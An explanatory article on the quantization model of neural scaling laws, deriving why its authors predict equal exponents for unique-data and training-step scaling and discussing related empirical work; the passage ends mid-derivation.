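# The quantization model of neural scaling laws and its prediction that data and training-time exponents coincide

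## What do neural scaling laws measure, and which exponents are being compared?

A neural scaling law is an empirical power law that describes how a neural network's average error on unseen data falls as the network gets larger, its training set grows, or its training runs longer. Developers use these laws to plan: they train a series of small, cheap models, fit a curve to the errors, and estimate how a much more expensive model would do. Why the laws hold is still an open question. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers one explanation. It predicts, among other things, that error falls with the same exponent whether a network is short of unique data or training time. Much of the literature uses "data" for both shortages, so the prediction looks like a truism unless one separates them.

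### Loss and the power law

Most of the evidence concerns language models. A language model is trained to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the preceding text. If it gave probability $p$ to the token that actually came next, its cross-entropy loss on that prediction is $-\ln p$, measured in nats. The loss is 0.69 nats when $p$ is one half and 4.6 nats when $p$ is one hundredth. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so giving every token equal probability would produce a loss of 10.8 nats. Scaling laws describe the test loss, which is the average loss over many tokens of text not used in training. Some researchers report it in bits (one nat is 1.44 bits) or in bits per byte of text. Changing the unit rescales the curve but does not change its exponent.

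A scaling law in some resource $X$, say the number of parameters, has the form

$$L(X) = L_\infty + cX^{-a},$$

provided that nothing else is in short supply. The constant $L_\infty$ is the irreducible loss, which remains however far $X$ grows. Text is partly unpredictable (many words could follow "she walked into the"), so even a perfect model would have some loss. The remainder, $L - L_\infty$, is the reducible loss, and $a$ is the scaling exponent. Taking logarithms gives $\ln(L - L_\infty) = \ln c - a \ln X$. On a plot with logarithmic axes the reducible loss is therefore a straight line, and $a$ is its steepness.

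Suppose the irreducible loss is 1.5 nats, the current loss is 2.5 nats, and the exponent is 0.076, the value Kaplan and colleagues fitted for parameter count. Ten times as many parameters would multiply the reducible loss by $10^{-0.076}$, or about 0.84, and lower the total loss to 2.34 nats. The geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct tokens would rise from 8.2 to 9.6 per cent. Another tenfold increase would lower the loss by a further 0.13 nats. Halving the original reducible loss would take about 9,000 times the original number of parameters.

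The floor, $L_\infty$, matters when comparing exponents from different studies. Kaplan and colleagues fitted pure power laws without it, though they noted that the curves must flatten before they reach zero. Fitting the two losses in the example, 2.5 and 2.34, in the same way would give an exponent of 0.029 instead of 0.076. Exponents can also depend on the experimental setup. In *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, a review for physicists, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) point to work in which the exponent depends on how the data are preprocessed or on whether the network learns its own features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly treats a scaling law as a local empirical model because the slope can differ between experimental regimes.

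### Unique examples, tokens and steps

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a network, and $N$ is the number of them. Training adjusts them over $S$ steps. At each step, an algorithm called the optimizer takes a batch of $B$ examples ($B$ is the batch size), computes how the loss on that batch would respond to a small change in each parameter, and shifts the parameters to lower the loss. For a language model, an example is a single token to predict together with the text before it, so examples are counted in tokens. An epoch is one full pass over the training set, so single-epoch training uses each example once and multi-epoch training reuses the same examples.

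A standard training run by Kaplan and colleagues lasted 250,000 steps, with 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens in each batch, so it processed about 131 billion tokens. The training part of their corpus held only about 22 billion tokens, which the run went through about six times. Papers on scaling have used "data" to mean the size of the training corpus (here 22 billion tokens), the number of tokens processed (131 billion), and the training time (250,000 steps).

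Papers on scaling laws use $D$ for different quantities. Kaplan and colleagues use it for the size of a limited dataset in one formula, but set $D = B \cdot S$, batch size times training steps, when they consider how to divide a compute budget. The Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022 and many developers have since adopted, adds a power-law term in training tokens to one in parameters. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out that this law assumes every token is unique, so it does not address repetition. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), $D$ is the number of fresh examples processed, at 4,096 per step, which the appendix distinguishes from the size of a stored training set. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, use $U$ for unique tokens and $D$ for the total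 processed.

Let $D$ stand for unique examples only, and $B \cdot S$ for examples processed. Three exponents then need names:

- $\alpha_N$ is the exponent of loss in the number of parameters, when neither data nor training time is limiting.
- $\alpha_D$ is the exponent in the number of unique examples, with a large enough network and as many passes over the dataset as help.
- $\alpha_S$ is the exponent in training steps, when every example is fresh and the network is again large enough.

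The condition "as many passes as help" matters because a repeated token is not worth the same as a new one. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 epochs and worked out, for each run with repetition, how many fresh tokens a single pass would have needed to reach the same loss. If two passes over one billion tokens match a single pass over 1.9 billion, each repeated token was worth 0.9 of a fresh one. Tokens in the second epoch were worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of fresh ones at every training budget they tried. Later epochs were worth less. For models trained on only five tokens per parameter, the average value of a repeated token had dropped to zero or below by the eighth epoch, whereas at 300 tokens per parameter it was still about 0.65. About a quarter of the repeated runs that could be compared with a single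 pass over the same text ended at a higher loss than that pass, because the network had begun to overfit.

Measuring $\alpha_D$ therefore means finding the best stopping point separately for each dataset size. Kaplan and colleagues did this by early stopping, which halts training when the test loss stops improving. Xu and colleagues also tune other settings, defining the loss at a given amount of unique data as the lowest that any choice of epochs, learning rate and regularization can reach. In one of their comparisons, a model with 257 million parameters trained on 100 million unique tokens reached a loss of 3.88 with a conventional setting of weight decay (a pull on the parameters towards zero, which discourages overfitting) and 3.42 once they had tuned the weight decay along with the rest. An improvement that shrank the reducible loss by the same factor at every dataset size would leave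 $\alpha_D$ unchanged, but one that shrank it by a larger factor for small datasets would lower $\alpha_D$. Poor tuning can therefore give the wrong exponent even if each measured loss is accurate.

### An equality by arithmetic and an equality with content

In single-epoch training at constant batch size, the number of tokens processed is $B \cdot S$ with $B$ fixed. If the loss follows a power law in tokens, then

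$$L - L_\infty = c\,(BS)^{-a} = (cB^{-a})\,S^{-a}.$$

The constant in front changes and the exponent does not. *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) uses exactly this step: with the learning rate and batch size fixed, the sample budget is proportional to the training step, so exponents derived for the one carry over to the other. Nothing about networks or text enters into it. A study that trains for one epoch, plots loss against tokens, plots the same losses against steps, and finds equal slopes has confirmed a multiplication. (The slopes can come apart if the batch size varies from run to run. Should $B$ grow in proportion to $S^b$, an exponent of $a$ in tokens becomes $a(1+b)$ in steps. That too is only arithmetic.)

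Michaud and colleagues instead predict that $\alpha_D = \alpha_S$, where $D$ is the size of a dataset that training may pass over many times and $S$ is the number of training steps. Testing this takes two experiments. In the first, the researcher trains a large network on a fixed set of $D$ examples until the test loss stops improving, records the best loss, and repeats the process with a bigger set. In the second, the researcher trains on an unlimited supply of fresh examples and records the loss after $S$ steps. The dataset limits the loss in the first experiment, because its examples do not contain enough information about what the network has yet to learn, while the number of steps limits it in the second.

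No identity links those two limits, so their exponents could well differ. For instance, a change of optimizer might in principle speed up the step-limited network without adding any information to the data-limited network's dataset. Michaud and colleagues distinguish the two cases but call both "data scaling", one multi-epoch and the other single-epoch. Most published "data exponents" for language models come from training with a single pass or close to it, so they are evidence about $\alpha_S$ at least as much as about $\alpha_D$.

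### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

A mismatch between two observations partly motivated the quantization model. Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's average loss falls smoothly with scale over several orders of magnitude. But researchers who track a single ability sometimes find that it is absent at first and then appears within a short stretch of training or at a particular model size.

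The best-studied case is the induction head. Transformers, the networks behind nearly all language models, contain attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the predicted probability of the token that came after it. If "Mrs" preceded "Dursley" earlier in a passage, the head makes "Dursley" a more likely prediction after the next "Mrs". The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones, so it does not depend on memorised phrases. It requires two heads in successive layers, the first of which marks each token with the identity of the one before it.

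Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tracked the formation of induction heads in 34 transformers. They measured how much a model gained from more preceding text by subtracting its loss on the 500th token of a passage from its loss on the 50th. Early in training the gain was below 0.15 nats. It rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens and stayed there for the rest of training. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models, which cannot form the two-part circuit behind these heads, showed no such change until the researchers altered the architecture so that one layer sufficed. Removing the heads from small trained models eliminated much of the gain. For large models, the evidence that induction heads cause the improvement is mostly correlational, but the change is abrupt whatever its cause.

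Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that batch size and context length predict when induction heads emerge, and that model size, from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, adds nothing to the prediction. It matters whether one counts steps or tokens because, according to their fitted formula, doubling the batch size makes induction heads emerge about 23 per cent sooner in steps but about 55 per cent later in tokens.

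Induction heads are unusual because their formation is visible in the average loss, as a small bump. This bump is the only place where Olsson and colleagues found that the curve was not convex. The loss is averaged over many thousands of tokens, and they remark that the arrival of an ability such as arithmetic would be microscopic on the curve. A smooth curve is therefore compatible both with many sudden changes, each too small to see, and with gradual improvement everywhere, and the example of induction heads is not enough to tell which is happening.

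Michaud and colleagues proposed that what a network learns consists of discrete skills or pieces of knowledge, which they called quanta, and that the network learns them in order of how often they help prediction. If those frequencies follow a power law, the many small drops in loss from learning individual quanta average out to a power law. With some further assumptions about what it takes to learn each quantum, the data exponent $\alpha_D$ equals the training-time exponent $\alpha_S$.

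## How can skills learned one at a time produce a smooth loss curve?

When a small transformer learns to add five-digit numbers, its loss falls in a series of bumps. Nanda and Lieberum (2022), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, split that loss into six parts, one for each digit of the answer. Each part stays high for a while, drops quickly and then levels off. The drops happen at different times, and six are too few to give a smooth total. Nanda and Lieberum speculated that a large language model acquires so many separate mechanisms, at so many different times, that the bumps merge into a smooth curve, and that scaling laws might reflect the statistics of those mechanisms.

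They did not say which statistics would produce a power law. Michaud and colleagues, who name Nanda's conjecture as a strong influence, attribute the power law to how often each quantum helps prediction.

### Three hypotheses

Michaud and colleagues define a quantum as an indivisible module that retrieves a fact, implements an algorithm or provides some other basic skill. The name alludes to Max Planck's assumption in 1900 that energy comes in discrete chunks. It is unrelated to the usual meaning of "quantization" in machine learning, which is storing numbers at low precision. Michaud gave some examples of quanta in the interview *Eric Michaud on Scaling, Grokking and Quantum Interpretability*. Putting a comma after "however" helps so often that even small language models do it. Predicting where a line of text will break requires counting the lengths of the lines before it. Knowing where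 a particular physicist works might help with one token in a million, or one in a billion.

The model rests on three hypotheses about quanta:

1. Many prediction problems break down into a list of quanta. A network either has or has not learned each one, and its loss depends only on which ones it has learned.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and an optimally trained network learns the most useful ones first. Michaud and colleagues call the ordered list the Q Sequence.
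3. The frequencies with which predictions use the quanta follow a power law.

The ordering lets us describe a network with a single number, $n$. A network that has learned $n$ quanta has learned the first $n$ on the list, and a better network has learned those and some more. This is a substantial assumption, because large networks might instead make the same predictions using different methods from small ones. Michaud and colleagues leave that possibility open.

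Even a "discrete" mechanism forms gradually, because training changes the parameters by small amounts. Michaud conceded in the interview that one could measure a network's distance from a working version of some algorithm and see it shrink smoothly. But he claims that, as far as the loss is concerned, a mechanism is half-working for only a short part of training and is otherwise either absent or present. Nanda and Lieberum tentatively suggested why this transition might be short. In a mechanism with two parts, such as the pair of attention heads behind induction, each part lowers the loss only if the other works. Training therefore pushes weakly on both parts at first, but as one improves, the push on the other grows and progress accelerates. Their evidence came from toy problems, and Nanda later commented that the question needs "much more evidence from real models".

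The second hypothesis also treats quanta as independent, although some skills clearly build on others. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a hierarchy of dependencies might be more realistic. Dependencies may not change the order much. If every use of a composite skill also uses one of its components, that component is needed at least as often, so a ranking by frequency already places it no lower. A dependency could still make the model learn the composite skill later than its frequency alone would suggest.

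### From use frequencies to loss

Let $p_k$ be the use frequency of the $k$-th quantum, that is, the share of examples on which it helps. The third hypothesis gives

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}, \qquad \zeta(\alpha+1) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} k^{-(\alpha+1)}.$$

The zeta function in the denominator is a constant that makes the shares add up to one. It is finite only if $\alpha$ is greater than zero.

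Suppose that each example uses exactly one quantum. Suppose also that the average loss on the examples that use a given quantum is $b$ before the network learns it and $a$ afterwards, with the same $a$ and $b$ for every quantum. A network that has learned the first $n$ quanta then has a mean loss of

$$L_n = a\sum_{k=1}^{n} p_k + b\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} p_k = a + (b-a)\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} p_k.$$

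The second step uses the fact that the shares add up to one. Everything above $a$ comes from the examples whose quantum the network has not learned yet. When $n$ is large, neighbouring terms of the remaining sum are nearly equal, so an integral approximates it well:

$$\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} p_k \approx \frac{1}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}\int_n^{\infty} k^{-(\alpha+1)}\,dk = \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}.$$

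Therefore

$$L_n - L_\infty \approx \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}, \qquad L_\infty = a.$$

The reducible loss is a power law in the number of quanta learned. Its exponent, $\alpha$, is one less than the exponent of the use frequencies because the loss is an integral over the tail of their distribution.

Michaud and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.4$ in their main toy experiment, which makes $\zeta(1 + \alpha)$ about 3.106. The most used quantum is then used in 32 per cent of all examples, the second in 12 per cent and the third in 7 per cent. The figures for less used quanta are below.

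| Quanta learned, $n$ | Examples that use the $n$-th quantum | Reducible loss removed by the $n$-th quantum, as a share of the initial amount | Reducible loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 78 | 1.28% | 31.4% |
| 100 | 1 in 1,960 | 0.051% | 12.7% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 49,200 | 0.0020% | 5.08% |

Going from 10 to 100 quanta multiplies the reducible loss by 0.405, and going from 100 to 1,000 multiplies it by 0.399. An exact power law would give $10^{-0.4}$, or 0.398, both times. The curve is therefore very close to a straight line on logarithmic axes after the first ten quanta.

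Averaging over all examples hides the individual steps. Suppose learning a quantum lowers the loss by 3 nats on each example that uses it, which raises the probability of the correct token about twentyfold. Because few examples use any one of the later quanta, the hundredth lowers the mean loss by only 0.0015 nats and the thousandth by 0.00006. The steps also shrink relative to the remaining loss, since the $n$-th quantum removes a fraction of roughly $\alpha/n$ of it, which is 4 per cent for the tenth, 0.4 per cent for the hundredth and 0.04 per cent for the thousandth.

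Language models have much smaller exponents than 0.4, so far more of their loss comes from rare skills. If $\alpha$ were 0.076, the exponent Kaplan and colleagues fitted for parameter count, a network that had learned the thousand most used quanta would still have 57 per cent of its reducible loss. After the million most used, it would still have about a third.

### How the number of quanta depends on the number of parameters

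Nobody can simply count the quanta in a language model, so the model needs a link from $n$ to something measurable. For parameters, Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum takes up the same capacity, $C$ parameters. A network with $N$ parameters has room for about $N/C$ quanta, and if nothing else limits it,

$$L(N) - L_\infty \propto (N/C)^{-\alpha} \propto N^{-\alpha}.$$

So $\alpha_N = \alpha$, and $C$ affects only the constant in front. In the worked example, a network of 5,000 parameters would learn a hundred quanta if each took 50 parameters. If each took 500, the network would need 50,000 parameters to reach the same loss, but the slope would not change.

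Skills as different as arithmetic and comma placement are unlikely to need equal capacity. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which uses the quantization model to argue that architectures able to express more kinds of computation should scale better, lets each task need a different number of parameters, $C_k$. Its idealised learner learns tasks in order of frequency until it runs out of parameters. If $C_k$ varies without any trend, its average replaces $C$ and the exponent stays the same. Frequency would then not be quite the best order, because a network with limited capacity should rank quanta by the loss they save per parameter. A trend in $C_k$ would change the exponent. If $C_k$ grows as $k^c$, the first $n$ quanta need a number of parameters proportional to $n^{1+c}$, so $\alpha_N$ becomes $\alpha/(1+c)$. With $\alpha = 0.4$ and $c = 0.5$, that is 0.27.

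Michaud and colleagues tested whether $\alpha_N = \alpha$ on multitask sparse parity, a synthetic task made of many separate parity puzzles whose frequencies follow a chosen power law. They trained networks of different widths for several values of $\alpha$. The measured $\alpha_N$ was below $\alpha$ when $\alpha$ was small and above it when $\alpha$ was large. They suspect that a network's size affects both its capacity and how well training works.

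Larger networks learn more from the same data, so adding parameters can partly make up for a shortage of data. The original model does not allow for this, because parameters and data each set a separate upper limit on $n$, and the smaller limit determines the loss. Xu and colleagues let model size and unique data determine $n$ jointly but keep the same argument from use frequencies to loss. The relation between $n$ and the loss can therefore hold even if the original account of what limits $n$ is too simple.

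### When rare quanta save more

The derivation also assumed that every quantum saves the same amount per use. One might expect rare ones to save more, since a rare token is harder to guess without the relevant knowledge. In an appendix, Michaud and colleagues work out a case of this kind. Each quantum now predicts one particular token. Before learning it, the network ignores the context and gives the token a probability equal to its overall frequency, for a loss of $-\ln p_k$. After learning it, the network predicts the token with certainty, so its loss is zero. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the tenth quantum saves 4.4 nats per use, the hundredth 7.6 and the thousandth 10.8. The mean loss is

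$$L_n \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\left[(\alpha+1)\ln n + \frac{\alpha+1}{\alpha} + \ln\zeta(\alpha+1)\right].$$

Michaud and colleagues describe the term with $\ln n$ as a small logarithmic correction, and the curve does become a power law with exponent $\alpha$ in the limit, but it converges slowly. For $\alpha = 0.4$, the formula implies a local steepness of about 0.22 at ten quanta, 0.30 at a thousand and 0.34 at a million. For $\alpha = 0.076$, it would be only about 0.042 at a million quanta. Over any range that an experiment could cover, the curve would look nearly straight and a fit would underestimate $\alpha$. The correction matters less when comparing $\alpha_D$ with $\alpha_S$, because in the quantization model both data and training steps affect the loss through $n$.

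A second variant keeps the starting loss of $-\ln p_k$ but has learning multiply the correct token's probability by a fixed factor $r$. Learning any quantum then lowers the loss on its token by $\ln r$, whatever its frequency, and the overall loss is again a pure power law above a constant floor. This variant is somewhat unnatural because $r$ must be small. No probability can exceed one, so $r$ can be at most $1/p_1$, which is 3.1 for $\alpha = 0.4$. Learning the thousandth quantum would therefore raise its token's probability from 0.002 per cent to at most 0.006 per cent.

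The exponent of the loss changes little if the saving per use varies slowly with rank, as in the logarithmic case, but it shifts if the saving itself follows a power law. If the saving fell as $k^{-0.1}$, the exponent would be 0.5 instead of 0.4, and if it grew as $k^{0.1}$, the exponent would be 0.3. The use frequencies need not follow a power law as long as frequency multiplied by saving does.

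### Examples that use several quanta

Michaud and colleagues borrow terms from genetics, calling an example monogenic if predicting it depends on a single quantum, as cystic fibrosis depends on a single gene, and polygenic if several quanta affect the prediction.

The sum above assumes monogenic examples because it groups examples by quantum and adds up the groups' losses. The shares $p_k$ add up to one only if every example belongs to exactly one group. An example that uses both the fifth quantum and the fiftieth belongs to two groups, so it has no single "before" and "after" loss. Such examples seem to be the norm in real text. When Michaud and colleagues followed individual tokens across language models of increasing size, the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes, and only some showed one sharp drop.

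The power law can still hold when examples use several quanta, if the reductions in loss add up. Let $\Delta_k$ be the average reduction from quantum $k$ on the examples that use it. Learning that quantum lowers the mean loss by $p_k\Delta_k$, however many other quanta those examples use, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. The shares $p_k$ then no longer add up to one, but the tail of the sum has the same shape as before. Michaud and colleagues have this additive case in mind when they attribute gradual improvement on a token to many quanta.

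The reductions in loss from different quanta need not add up, though. Suppose that each example involves two quanta, drawn independently according to their use frequencies, and that the network gains nothing until it has learned both. If $u$ is the share of use frequency that belongs to unlearned quanta, the share of unsolved examples is $1-(1-u)^2$, which is close to $2u$ when $u$ is small. With $\alpha = 0.4$, that share is 23.8 per cent after the network has learned a hundred quanta and 9.9 per cent after a thousand. The constant roughly doubles, but the exponent still tends to 0.4. If either quantum is enough on its own, as when a network could complete a phrase from memory or by copying it from earlier in the text, the unsolved share becomes $u^2$ and the exponent doubles to 0.8. The prediction $\alpha_N = \alpha$ is therefore little affected when skills require each other, but could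 be badly wrong when they can replace each other.

Polygenic examples also make the discreteness hypothesis harder to refute. A token would count as monogenic if its loss dropped suddenly and as highly polygenic if its loss fell gradually, so no single curve could contradict the theory. Michaud and colleagues call the idea that everything a model learns is discrete "probably our riskiest assumption", and grant that it might be simpler to treat scaling as a smooth process from the start.

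### Why should use frequencies follow a power law?

The loss curve looks smooth because it is made of many small steps, but its power-law shape comes entirely from the third hypothesis. If a task had a thousand equally frequent quanta, learning each one would remove a thousandth of the reducible loss, and the loss would fall in a straight line on ordinary axes until it reached its floor. If use frequencies instead halved every hundred ranks, the reducible loss would halve with every hundred quanta learned, which is exponential decay. Both curves would look smooth from a distance, but neither would be a power law.

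Michaud and colleagues assume that hypothesis rather than derive it. "We also assume that there's this power law", Michaud said in the interview, referring to how useful the quanta are. The assumption has some precedent in word frequencies, which fall roughly as a power of the words' rank (Zipf's law). Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, fitted such a law to the first 20,469 words of a book from a standard collection of test files. He also showed that if a set of discrete features follows Zipf's law, a learner that must see each feature once before it can handle it has a power-law learning curve. Michaud and colleagues regard this as arguably the closest earlier work to their own. Hutter's model covers growing datasets, and they added parameters and training time.

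But Zipf's law for words does not establish a similar law for quanta, because skills don't correspond one-to-one with words. Predicting the comma after "however" is a skill tied to a single word, while induction helps predict tokens of every kind. Michaud and colleagues tried to estimate the frequencies of quanta by grouping a small language model's predictions, and the result was only roughly compatible with the power law they needed.

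The power law must also extend well beyond the quanta a network has learned so far. In the worked example, the list of quanta never ends. If it stopped at 500, with $\alpha$ still at 0.4, the reducible loss would fall from 26.5 per cent of its initial value after ten quanta to 6.5 per cent after a hundred, a slope of 0.61 compared with 0.39 for the endless list over the same range. The main experiment on multitask sparse parity had 500 puzzles, so its exponents would probably differ somewhat from the predicted ones even if every other assumption held.

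The model explains one power law by assuming another. This is a fair objection for parameter scaling alone, because $\alpha$ is free and can be set to match whatever $\alpha_N$ an experiment finds. But the same $\alpha$ also fixes the exponents for unique data and for training steps, which researchers can measure separately.

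## Why would the data and training-time exponents be equal?

A network large enough to learn every quantum can still fail to learn the rare ones, either because its training set contains too few examples of them or because training stops too soon. Michaud and colleagues derive a scaling exponent for each case. The two exponents are equal because, in their model, a quantum that is half as frequent takes twice as much data and twice as many steps to learn.

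### How much data a rare quantum needs

Suppose a network can train on $D$ unique examples for as many passes as are useful. Michaud and colleagues assume that it can learn a quantum only if at least $\tau$ of those examples use it, and that $\tau$ is the same for every quantum. They see a precedent in the small algorithmic tasks used to study grokking, a delayed jump from memorising the training examples to handling new ones.

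About $Dp_k$ of the examples use the $k$-th quantum, so the last quantum that the network can learn, the $n$-th, satisfies

$$D\,p_n = \tau.$$

Putting in the power law for $p_n$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \left(\frac{D}{\tau\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\right)^{1/(\alpha+1)}.$$

The reducible loss is proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, and therefore

$$L(D) - L_\infty \propto \left(\frac{D}{\tau}\right)^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}, \qquad \alpha_D = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+1}.$$

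In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer network on parity puzzles. In each puzzle, the network must determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits, hidden in a string of 32, is odd or even. It needed about 800 examples of a puzzle to learn it, which gives a realistic value for the threshold $\tau$. With $\tau = 800$ and $\alpha = 0.4$, the training set must contain 1.6 million examples to cover the hundredth quantum and 39 million to cover the thousandth. Ten times as many quanta therefore require 25 times as much data but only ten times as many parameters, which is why $\alpha_D$ is smaller than $\alpha_N$.

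The loss depends on the threshold $\tau$ only through the ratio $D/\tau$, so a training method that learns more from each example, by the same factor for every quantum, shifts the curve without changing its slope. Xu and colleagues report an improvement that might be of this kind. They added a second loss, computed on copies of the text with randomly masked tokens, and estimated that at 200 to 400 million unique tokens this had the same effect as using about 1.3 times as much unique data. If the factor stayed at 1.3 for larger datasets, this would be equivalent to dividing $\tau$ by 1.3, and $\alpha_D$ would not change.

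### A learner that needs one example

Hutter had derived the same data exponent two years earlier, in *Learning Curve Theory*, for a learner with a threshold of one. The inputs in his model are discrete items, such as words, and each has a fixed label. The learner stores every labelled item it meets, recalls the label if the item comes up again, and fails on anything new. A training set of $D$ items lacks the $k$-th item with probability $(1-p_k)^D$, so the expected error on the next item is

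$$E_D = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} p_k\,(1-p_k)^D.$$

Items much more frequent than $1/D$ are almost certainly in the training set and add almost nothing to this sum. Items much rarer than $1/D$ are almost certainly missing and add their full frequency. The boundary lies around $p_n = 1/D$, which is the condition $Dp_n = \tau$ with $\tau = 1$. For $p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, the error therefore falls as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. Hutter fitted power laws to the learning curves for $\alpha = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ and found exponents close to the predicted 0.5 and 0.091.

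He also tried other frequency distributions. If frequencies fall exponentially with rank, the loss falls exponentially in the number of quanta learned. But that number grows only as the logarithm of $D$, so the error is again a power law in $D$, with an exponent of 1. A power law in $D$ is therefore weak evidence that use frequencies follow a power law. An exponent well below 1 is better evidence, at least within this kind of model.

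A single run of Hutter's model does not produce a recognizable curve, because he scores only one prediction at each dataset size, and it is either right or wrong. When the expected error is 1 per cent, the standard deviation is 10 per cent, so it takes many more than a hundred runs to see the trend. Averaging the errors over the course of a run does not change the exponent, and it reduces the noise enough that one long run shows the trend. Scoring a large test set at each size, as researchers do with neural networks, would also remove most of the noise.

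Luck in the choice of training data would remain. An item expected to appear once is absent from 37 per cent of training sets, and one expected to appear three times is absent from 5 per cent. Michaud and colleagues point out that a threshold much greater than one lowers the variance. With $\tau = 800$, the number of examples that use a given quantum typically varies by 3 or 4 per cent between training sets. A quantum whose expected count is 10 per cent above the threshold falls short in about one training set in 300. A high threshold therefore sharpens the border between learned and unlearned quanta without changing the exponent.

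*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) classifies both models as data memorisation. That description fits Hutter's learner exactly but the quantization model only partly, because a network that has learned a parity puzzle solves instances it has never seen. Both models do assume that examples of one skill don't help in learning another, and this may well be false for real networks.

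Hutter wrote that he did not know whether the relation between $\alpha$ and the data exponent was an artifact of his model. The relation does hold in the more realistic case where labels are noisy. The learner must then average over repeated sightings of an item, which for squared error adds a term that shrinks as $1/D$. Since $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ is less than 1, the original term shrinks more slowly and still determines the exponent.

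His model explains little about training time, though, beyond the fact that the two exponents are equal by arithmetic when training makes a single pass over the data. The learner masters an item the first time it sees it, so the number of training steps never limits it while it has enough data.

### How many steps a rare quantum needs

If the supply of fresh examples is unlimited, the number of training steps $S$ can be the constraint. Michaud and colleagues suggest that if the gradients for learning the quanta follow a power law, the times needed to learn them may too. They then assume that the number of steps needed to learn quantum $k$ is proportional to $1/p_k$.

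One can see where that proportionality might come from by supposing that each quantum has parameters of its own. Write $\theta_k$ for the parameters of the $k$-th quantum and $\ell_k$ for the mean loss on the examples that use it. Only a share $p_k$ of all examples contributes to the gradient for $\theta_k$, so on average a step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes these parameters by

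$$-\eta\,p_k\,\nabla \ell_k(\theta_k).$$

If all quanta start from equivalent positions and their losses $\ell_k$ have the same shape, they go through the same stages at speeds proportional to $p_k$, so a quantum that is half as frequent takes twice as long to reach each stage.

Nam and colleagues solved a model in which this happens exactly. The strength of each skill is the product of two trainable numbers, which speed up each other's growth like the two-part mechanisms that Nanda and Lieberum described. Let $r_k$ be the strength of the $k$-th skill as a fraction of its final value, and $r_0$ the fraction at the start. Then

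$$r_k(S) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1}{r_0} - 1\right)e^{-c\,p_k S}},$$

where $c$ depends on the learning rate and on the size of the output the network has to produce. The skill reaches half its final strength after $\ln(1/r_0 - 1)/(c\,p_k)$ steps, and every skill follows the same curve stretched in time by $1/p_k$. Nam and colleagues also trained a transformer on five parity puzzles with $\alpha = 0.9$, and the times at which the skills began to emerge grew with rank as $k^{\alpha+1}$, as the model predicts.

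The assumption has weaker support elsewhere. On their own 500 puzzles, Michaud and colleagues measured a learning time proportional to $p_k^{-0.81}$. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model usually underestimates $\alpha_S$ and proposes alternatives, including the "Domino model".

If the most used quantum takes $T$ steps, the $n$-th takes $Tn^{\alpha+1}$. In $S$ steps a network can therefore learn $n = (S/T)^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ quanta, and

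$$L(S) - L_\infty \propto \left(\frac{S}{T}\right)^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}, \qquad \alpha_S = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+1} = \alpha_D.$$

For $\alpha = 0.4$, the data and training-time exponents are both 0.286. The table shows the effect when one resource is limited and the others are plentiful.

| Limiting resource | Exponent | Growth in quanta learned from ten times as much | Reducible loss left after ten times as much | Increase needed to halve the reducible loss |
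|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.400 | 10 times | 40% | 5.7 times |
| Unique examples | 0.286 | 5.2 times | 52% | 11.3 times |
| Training steps | 0.286 | 5.2 times | 52% | 11.3 times |

The parameter exponent $\alpha$ is only slightly larger than the data and training-time exponents when all three are as small as those of language models. If $\alpha$ were 0.076, the other two would be 0.071.

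### What the equality does and does not require

Let $D_k$ be the number of unique examples a training set must contain before the $k$-th quantum is learnable, and $S_k$ the number of steps needed to learn it from fresh examples. The derivations amount to

$$D_k = \frac{\tau}{p_k}, \qquad S_k = \frac{T p_1}{p_k}.$$

The ratio $D_k/S_k$ is the same for every quantum, so a network that trains for $S$ steps learns the same number of quanta as one that trains to its limit on $\tau S/(Tp_1)$ unique examples. On logarithmic axes, one loss curve is therefore the other shifted sideways.

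That argument doesn't depend on use frequencies following a power law. If they followed some other distribution, the data and training-time curves would bend, but in the same way. The power law is needed only to make the slope constant.

The equality does not require sudden learning either. Suppose that the loss on the examples that use a quantum falls gradually, as some function $g(Dp_k)$ of the number of relevant examples in the training set. The reducible loss is then proportional to

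$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} p_k\,g(Dp_k) \propto D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$$

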